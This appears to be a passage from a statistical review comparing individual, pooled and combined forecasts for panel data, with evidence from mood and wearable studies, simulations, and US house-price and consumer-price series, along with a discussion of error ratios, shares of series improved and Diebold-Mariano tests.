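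Rudovic and colleagues calculated their hindsight weights from later scores only, so the fitted data did not pull the weights down. Their printed formula adds four ratios, one for each future date, but minimising the squared error they describe requires dividing one sum by another. They tried several sets of inputs and reported the one that performed best. If they chose it using the test results, 2.65 is somewhat too low. The test used 100 people selected for their long records, so the size of the gain is less certain than its direction.

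### Average levels and individual responses

If a forecaster shrinks a person's level and trend equally, the loss in accuracy depends on how people differ. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues, 2026) notes that people may differ in their baseline, their trajectory or their response to an exposure. A few observations are often enough to learn someone's usual level, but learning their trend or response takes many more.

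People's usual levels differ a great deal in data from wearable devices. In *A Formative Study of Brief Affective Text* (2026), a 33-week study of students, stable differences between people made up 53% to 91% of the variation, depending on the measure. If the weekly fluctuations are independent, the credibility formula gives the population average a weight of 0.47 after one week for the least stable measure and 0.09 for the most stable. After four weeks, the weights fall to 0.18 and 0.02. For measures like these, a short record is enough to establish someone's usual level.

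A study of depression separated levels from responses more directly. Balliu, Douglas and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized mood prediction from patterns of behavior collected with smartphones*, followed 183 students with symptoms of depression. They fitted models to the first 70% of each student's scores and forecast the rest from phone data on movement, sleep and social contact. A single model for all students explained less than 5% of the variation in later scores. Giving each student a personal intercept raised this to between 30% and 46%, depending on how the researchers filled the gaps between assessments. Fitting a separate model to each student, so that responses to the phone data could also differ, explained 37% to 66%.

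Much of the benefit therefore came from knowing each student's usual level. Responses also differed, sometimes in direction. More varied movement between places went with worse depression in one student and milder depression in another, so a pooled slope would be misleading for at least one of them. The highest figures are probably too high, because Balliu and colleagues tested those models against smooth curves drawn through the full record, including the scores used for fitting. Separate models also did best on the original scores, with gaps left unfilled.

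The gain from personal data also varies with the outcome. Nicolaou, Malialis and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Behavioural Forecasting*, trained models on many people's wearable data and then adjusted them to each new person. They summarise the reduction in error as 16% to 60%. In their table for forecasts eight days ahead, error fell by 35% to 51% for sleep, but for step counts the change ranged from a 19% fall to a 7% rise. A person's sleep varies little from day to day, so learning their usual hours improves the forecast a lot. In another data set, with about 22 hourly observations per person, personal adjustment raised the error by up to 40% at longer horizons.

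Nicolaou and colleagues do not clearly describe how they separated the data for adjusting a model from the data for testing it, a choice that can greatly affect the measured accuracy. In *Monitoring and Prediction of Mood in Elderly People during Daily Life Activities* (2026), personal models classified mood with up to 90% accuracy when tested on a random quarter of each person's data, but with less than 40% accuracy when the researchers held out a whole day at a time. Observations from the same day resemble one another, so a random split tests a model on observations very similar to those it was trained on.

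Kauppala, Susi and Kulathinal (2026), in *Modelling and Predicting Population‐Level Growth With Individual‐Level Information*, forecast the height and weight of Finnish boys. They used a boy's own growth parameters if he had earlier measurements and the population's if he did not. Where both forecasts were available, the individual ones were more accurate, even though most boys had only two earlier measurements. The individual parameters came from a model that had already shrunk them toward the population average, so choosing between the two forecasts still involved partial pooling. This shrinkage tended to make the individual forecasts too low for the heaviest boys.

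## Tests on house prices, consumer prices and simulated data

Most people in the medical studies had only a few observations. Economic records are usually much longer, which makes a subject's own model more likely to forecast well. Pesaran and colleagues compared subject, population and combined forecasts on simulated data, house prices in 362 US metropolitan areas and 187 categories of consumer prices. Their main measure is an error ratio, which is a method's mean squared error, averaged over all subjects, divided by that of the subject forecasts. A ratio of 0.9 means a 10% reduction in error.

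### The simulations

Each simulated data set has 100 subjects with records of 20, 50 or 100 periods. A subject's next outcome depends on its previous outcome, one outside predictor and noise. Pesaran and colleagues generated 10,000 data sets for each setting and used three levels of heterogeneity. At the lowest level, subjects differ only in their intercepts. At the middle level, the effects of both predictors vary too. At the highest level, all these differences are larger, so some outcomes hardly depend on the subject's previous value while others nearly repeat it.

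The researchers also chose the predictor values at the forecast date. In one version, both predictors equal the subject's own averages. In the other, both are one standard deviation above average for half the subjects and one standard deviation below for the rest.

The next table gives error ratios for three cases, all at the highest level of heterogeneity. The common and subject-specific weights are the estimated weights from the earlier sections, and empirical Bayes shrinks each coefficient separately.

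| Periods | Predictors | Population forecast | Equal weights | Common weight | Subject-specific weights | Empirical Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | At their averages | 0.819 | 0.860 | 0.895 | 0.900 | 0.937 |
| 20 | One standard deviation away | 1.049 | 0.806 | 0.855 | 0.786 | 0.881 |
| 100 | One standard deviation away | 1.572 | 1.113 | 0.995 | 0.993 | 0.995 |

In the first row the population forecast is the most accurate, even though subjects differ as much there as in any of the simulations. This is probably because the previous outcome already indicates each subject's usual level. Subjects' levels are far apart, so a pooled regression predicts that each outcome will be close to the previous one. When the previous outcome happens to equal the subject's average, repeating it is an excellent forecast.

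In the second row, the same population model does worse than the subject forecasts. Most subjects that are one standard deviation above their average will move much of the way back, at different speeds, but the population model predicts that they will stay where they are. Combining the forecasts works best here, and subject-specific weights cut the error by 21%. In the third row, 100 periods are enough to estimate each subject's coefficients well. The population forecast is 57% worse than the subject forecast, and no method cuts the error by as much as 1%.

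A parabola through the ratios at weights of 0, 0.5 and 1 puts the best fixed weight at about 0.96 in the first row, 0.47 in the second and 0.09 in the third. The estimated common weight achieves the lowest possible ratio in the third row, but in the first two its ratios are above the minimums of about 0.82 and 0.81. One cause is the double counting of estimation error, which makes the plug-in weight too low. The formula itself is another cause, because it assumes that predictors at the forecast date are typical of those in the record, whereas here the researchers chose their values. In the second row, even weights calculated from the true parameters gave a ratio of 0.861, worse than equal weights.

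In a supplement to the January 2026 version, Pesaran and colleagues write that equal weights do worse than estimated ones when heterogeneity is very low or very high. Their tables support this only for longer records. With 20 periods, equal weights did better than the estimated common weight at every level of heterogeneity. With 100 periods and widely varying slopes, equal weights did up to 12% worse than the subject forecasts, while the common weight was never worse than those forecasts on average in any setting.

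When only the intercepts differ between subjects, a forecaster who knows this can use a random-effects model to do better than either the common weight or the population forecast. The model gives every subject the same slopes and shrinks each subject's intercept toward the average. With 50 periods, predictors away from their averages and equal slopes, its ratio was 0.924, compared with 0.948 for the common weight and 0.997 for the population forecast. When slopes varied widely, its ratio rose to 1.504.

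### House prices and consumer prices

The house-price data are quarterly changes in inflation-adjusted prices from 1975 to early 2023. To forecast the next change in one area, the models use the latest changes in that area, in areas within 100 miles, in the region and in the whole country. The regional and national averages help account for booms and slumps that affect many areas at once. The researchers fit each model to the latest 60 quarters, forecast the next quarter, then move the window forward one quarter and repeat. This gives 128 forecasts per area, starting in 1991.

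The consumer-price data are monthly, from 1967 to 2022, and the window is 60 months. The predictors are the category's own inflation one, two and twelve months earlier, a measure of how all the categories move together, and two differences between interest rates. Each category has up to 599 forecasts. House prices are much easier to predict than consumer prices. A pooled regression explains more than 80% of the variation in house prices, compared with about 20% for consumer prices.

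| Method | House prices: error ratio | House prices: areas improved | Consumer prices: error ratio | Consumer prices: series improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population forecast | 0.920 | 61% | 0.878 | 44% |
| Equal weights | 0.878 | 91% | 0.895 | 80% |
| Common weight | 0.920 | 94% | 0.930 | 73% |
| Subject-specific weights | 0.921 | 94% | 0.897 | 97% |
| Empirical Bayes | 0.901 | 94% | 0.892 | 98% |

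For house prices, the population forecast and the common weight both cut average error by 8%, but the population forecast beat the subject forecast in only 61% of areas, while the common weight did so in 94%. For consumer prices, the population forecast had the lowest average error, but it was less accurate than the subject forecast in more than half the series.

The plain average did best for house prices, ahead of the estimated weights. The same parabola calculation gives a best fixed weight of about 0.62 for house prices and 0.85 for consumer prices, with an error ratio of about 0.87 in both cases. Fixed weights of only 0.24 and 0.28 would have matched the common weight's results. The estimates therefore appear to have given the population forecast much too little weight, and the double-counting error pushes in that direction. A forecaster in 1991 could have used equal weights but could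 not have known the best fixed ones.

Pesaran and colleagues also tried a fully Bayesian method, which requires the forecaster to state in advance how much coefficients are likely to vary. Under three different sets of assumptions, its error ratios for house prices were 0.908, 0.939 and 0.978. Empirical Bayes, which estimates this variation from the data, did better than all three.

### Average error and the share of series improved

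A method can have the lowest average error and still make most forecasts worse, because volatile series dominate an average of squared errors. Suppose there are ten price series, four volatile and six calm, with the following mean squared errors.

| | Subject forecast | Population forecast | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each volatile series | 50 | 42 | 46 |
| Each calm series | 2 | 2.4 | 1.95 |
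| Total for all ten | 212 | 182.4 | 195.7 |
| Error ratio | 1 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Series improved | | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The population forecast raises the error of every calm series by 20%, but those increases add only 2.4 to the total error, while its improvements on the four volatile series remove 32. The combined forecast improves every series, though it reduces the error of the volatile ones by only half as much. In the real consumer-price data, the gains from pooling must also have been larger in absolute terms than the losses, either because the improved series were more volatile or because their percentage gains were larger.

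Putting a positive weight on the population forecast lowers error relative to the subject forecast alone if that weight is less than twice the best one for the series. The population forecast alone has a weight of 1, so it beats the subject forecast only if the best weight is above 0.5. A fixed weight of 0.5 beats the subject forecast whenever the best weight is above 0.25. The shares in the results table therefore show how the best weights vary between series.

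| Best weight on the population forecast | House prices | Consumer prices |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 9% of areas | 20% of series |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 30% of areas | 36% of series |
| Above 0.5 | 61% of areas | 44% of series |

By the same rule, any fixed weight between 0 and 0.5 would have improved at least 80% of the consumer-price series, but the estimated common weight improved only 73%. No fixed weight between 0 and 1 could have produced both that share and the estimated weight's error ratio of 0.930, so the month-to-month changes in the estimated weight must have done some harm.

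Average error is the right measure for someone affected by errors in all the series, such as an investor with property in every area. Even that investor should weight each area by the amount invested there, because otherwise a volatile area with little money in it could determine which method looks best. The share of areas improved is more relevant to a builder who works in one city, since it is roughly the chance that the method will help there if nothing else distinguishes the city.

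That share ignores the size of each change, so an improvement of 0.1% counts as much as one of 30%. A compromise is to divide each series' error by its subject forecast's error before averaging. In the invented example, the resulting averages are 1.06 for the population forecast and 0.95 for the combined one, which reverses their order.

Pesaran and colleagues particularly emphasize avoiding very poor forecasts, and describe combinations and Bayesian methods as "insurance against poor performance". Among the eight methods in their main comparison, the subject forecast had the largest error for 44% of consumer-price series and the population forecast for 40%. None of the combinations was the worst, largely because a combination with a fixed weight between 0 and 1 can never have a higher mean squared error than the worse of the two original forecasts. Empirical Bayes has no such guarantee,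 so its results are more informative. It was never the worst method for a consumer-price series, and was the worst for only one of the 362 metropolitan areas.

### Usual and unusual predictor values

The researchers also grouped the forecasts by how far the predictors were from their averages. Because there were several predictors, they used the subject model's forecast as a single measure of distance. In the first group, this forecast was within a tenth of a standard deviation of its average over the window, which they counted as near. In the second, it was about one standard deviation above or below that average. The table gives error ratios.

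| Method | House prices, near average | House prices, one standard deviation away | Consumer prices, near average | Consumer prices, one standard deviation away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population forecast | 1.162 | 0.947 | 1.013 | 0.971 |
| Equal weights | 0.982 | 0.879 | 0.984 | 0.945 |
| Common weight | 0.961 | 0.932 | 0.987 | 0.953 |
| Subject-specific weights | 0.957 | 0.909 | 0.972 | 0.931 |
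| Empirical Bayes | 0.955 | 0.881 | 0.991 | 0.926 |

Every method did better, relative to the subject forecasts, when the predictors were further from their averages, where errors in a subject's slopes matter more. In the house-price models, the changes in an area, its neighbours, its region and the country probably move closely together, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate from 60 quarters.

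This result for the population forecast is the opposite of the one in the simulations with widely varying slopes. Slopes in the real data probably differ less relative to their estimation error. The way the researchers grouped the forecasts may also contribute. A subject forecast can be far from its average because its coefficients are wrong, so selecting such forecasts favours any method that pulls them back.

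The population forecast's ratio for consumer prices was 0.878 over all months, lower than in either group. Most of its advantage must therefore have come from other months, probably those with still more extreme predictor values. The subject models' mean squared error was also about 40% higher over all months than in either group. A forecaster who expects calm conditions may therefore gain less than 12% from pooling.

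The share of series improved was lower in both groups than overall. Empirical Bayes, for example, improved forecasts for 94% of metropolitan areas over all quarters, but for 52% when predictors were near their averages and 65% when they were one standard deviation away. Small samples explain part of the drop. If the forecasts are roughly normally distributed, each group contains only about 10 to 12 of an area's 128 forecasts, so chance has much more influence on which method appears more accurate.

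### Which differences are larger than chance

Pesaran and colleagues used the Diebold-Mariano test to separate real improvements from luck. For each series, the test takes the difference between two methods' squared errors at every date and compares the average difference with its standard error. The next table shows how many series had a method significantly better or worse than the subject forecast at the 5% level. The figures for equal weights come from the supplement.

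| Method | House prices: better | House prices: worse | Consumer prices: better | Consumer prices: worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population forecast | 60 | 6 | 35 | 60 |
| Equal weights | 158 | 0 | 79 | 14 |
| Common weight | 189 | 0 | 56 | 23 |
| Subject-specific weights | 240 | 0 | 137 | 0 |
| Empirical Bayes | 209 | 2 | 134 | 0 |

If the methods were equally accurate, chance would produce about nine significant results in each direction for house prices and about five for consumer prices. The six areas where the population forecast was significantly worse are therefore not evidence of real harm, but the 60 consumer-price series where it was significantly worse are. For most metropolitan areas, the test found no clear difference between the population and subject forecasts. These counts are less reliable than they appear because all the areas went through the same national booms and slumps.

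A second version of the test averages the difference in squared error across all series at each date, then checks whether that average is consistent over time. A value below −1.96 means the method was significantly more accurate than the subject forecasts. For house prices, the population forecast scored −9.45 and the common weight −22.93. Both cut average error by 8%, but the combined forecast's gain was steadier from quarter to quarter. For consumer prices, the population forecast scored −7.95, so it was significantly better on average, even though it was significantly worse for more series than it was better.

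### Other panel comparisons

Economists have also combined models that are more alike than a fully pooled regression and a separate regression for each subject. *A combined random effect and fixed effect forecast for panel data models* (Huang, Lee and Ullah, 2019) averages the forecasts of a fixed-effects model, which estimates a separate intercept for each subject, and a random-effects model, which shrinks the intercepts. Shrinkage makes the random-effects model more precise, but the model is biased if subjects with high intercepts also tend to have high predictor values.

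Their weight on the random-effects forecast is

weight = (q − 2) / H,

capped at 1, where q is the number of predictors. H is the Hausman statistic, which measures how far apart the two models' slopes are compared with the estimation error in that difference. This is a James-Stein weight, with slopes in place of subjects, and it requires at least three predictors.

Huang and colleagues simulated data with four predictors, five periods and either 20 or 100 subjects. The combined forecast beat the fixed-effects forecast at every level of correlation between the intercepts and the predictors. It beat the random-effects forecast only when that correlation was moderate or large and the intercepts varied a lot. With no correlation, the random-effects model is correct, so giving any weight to the fixed-effects model only adds noise. The combined forecast also did best for electricity and natural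 gas demand in the 50 US states and Washington, DC, using data from 1997 to 2012.

Combining does not always help much in such data. Huang and colleagues report that in 2002 Baltagi, Bresson and Pirotte compared 19 methods, including several shrinkage methods, on earlier state energy data and found that models with the same coefficients for every state forecast best. Separate regressions for each state gave some coefficients implausible signs. By contrast, Brücker and Siliverstovs found in 2006 that fixed effects and shrinkage beat full pooling in migration forecasts.

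Recent work has focused on models that include past outcomes. *Forecasting with Dynamic Panel Data Models* (2020) describes an empirical Bayes method for using these models to forecast large collections of short series.

Cornejo and Sosa-Escudero (2026), in *Machine Learning and Shrinkage in Dynamic Panel Forecasting*, compared several ways of shrinking intercepts, including empirical Bayes and penalised regressions. They simulated 20 or 100 subjects over 5 to 30 periods, fitted the models to the first 80% of each record and forecast the rest. When each outcome carried over 80% of the previous one, shrinkage gave the lowest error at every panel size and length. When it carried over only 20%, separate unshrunk intercepts often did best, though the error with shrinkage was usually only slightly higher.

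The credibility formula helps to explain the second result. When Cornejo and Sosa-Escudero gave every subject a nonzero intercept, the intercepts had the same variance as the noise, so k is 1. If the slopes were known, the best weight on the population average would be 0.20 with 4 estimation periods and 0.04 with 24. Shrinkage with such small weights brings little gain, and an error in choosing the weight can cancel it. When persistence is high, the estimated intercepts also absorb part of the least-squares bias in short records, and shrinking them probably helps to correct that bias.

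Cornejo and Sosa-Escudero found further support for shrinkage in data on company debt. In their simulations, however, every subject has the same slopes, so the simulation results do not cover the case where pooling did the most damage in Pesaran and colleagues' simulations.
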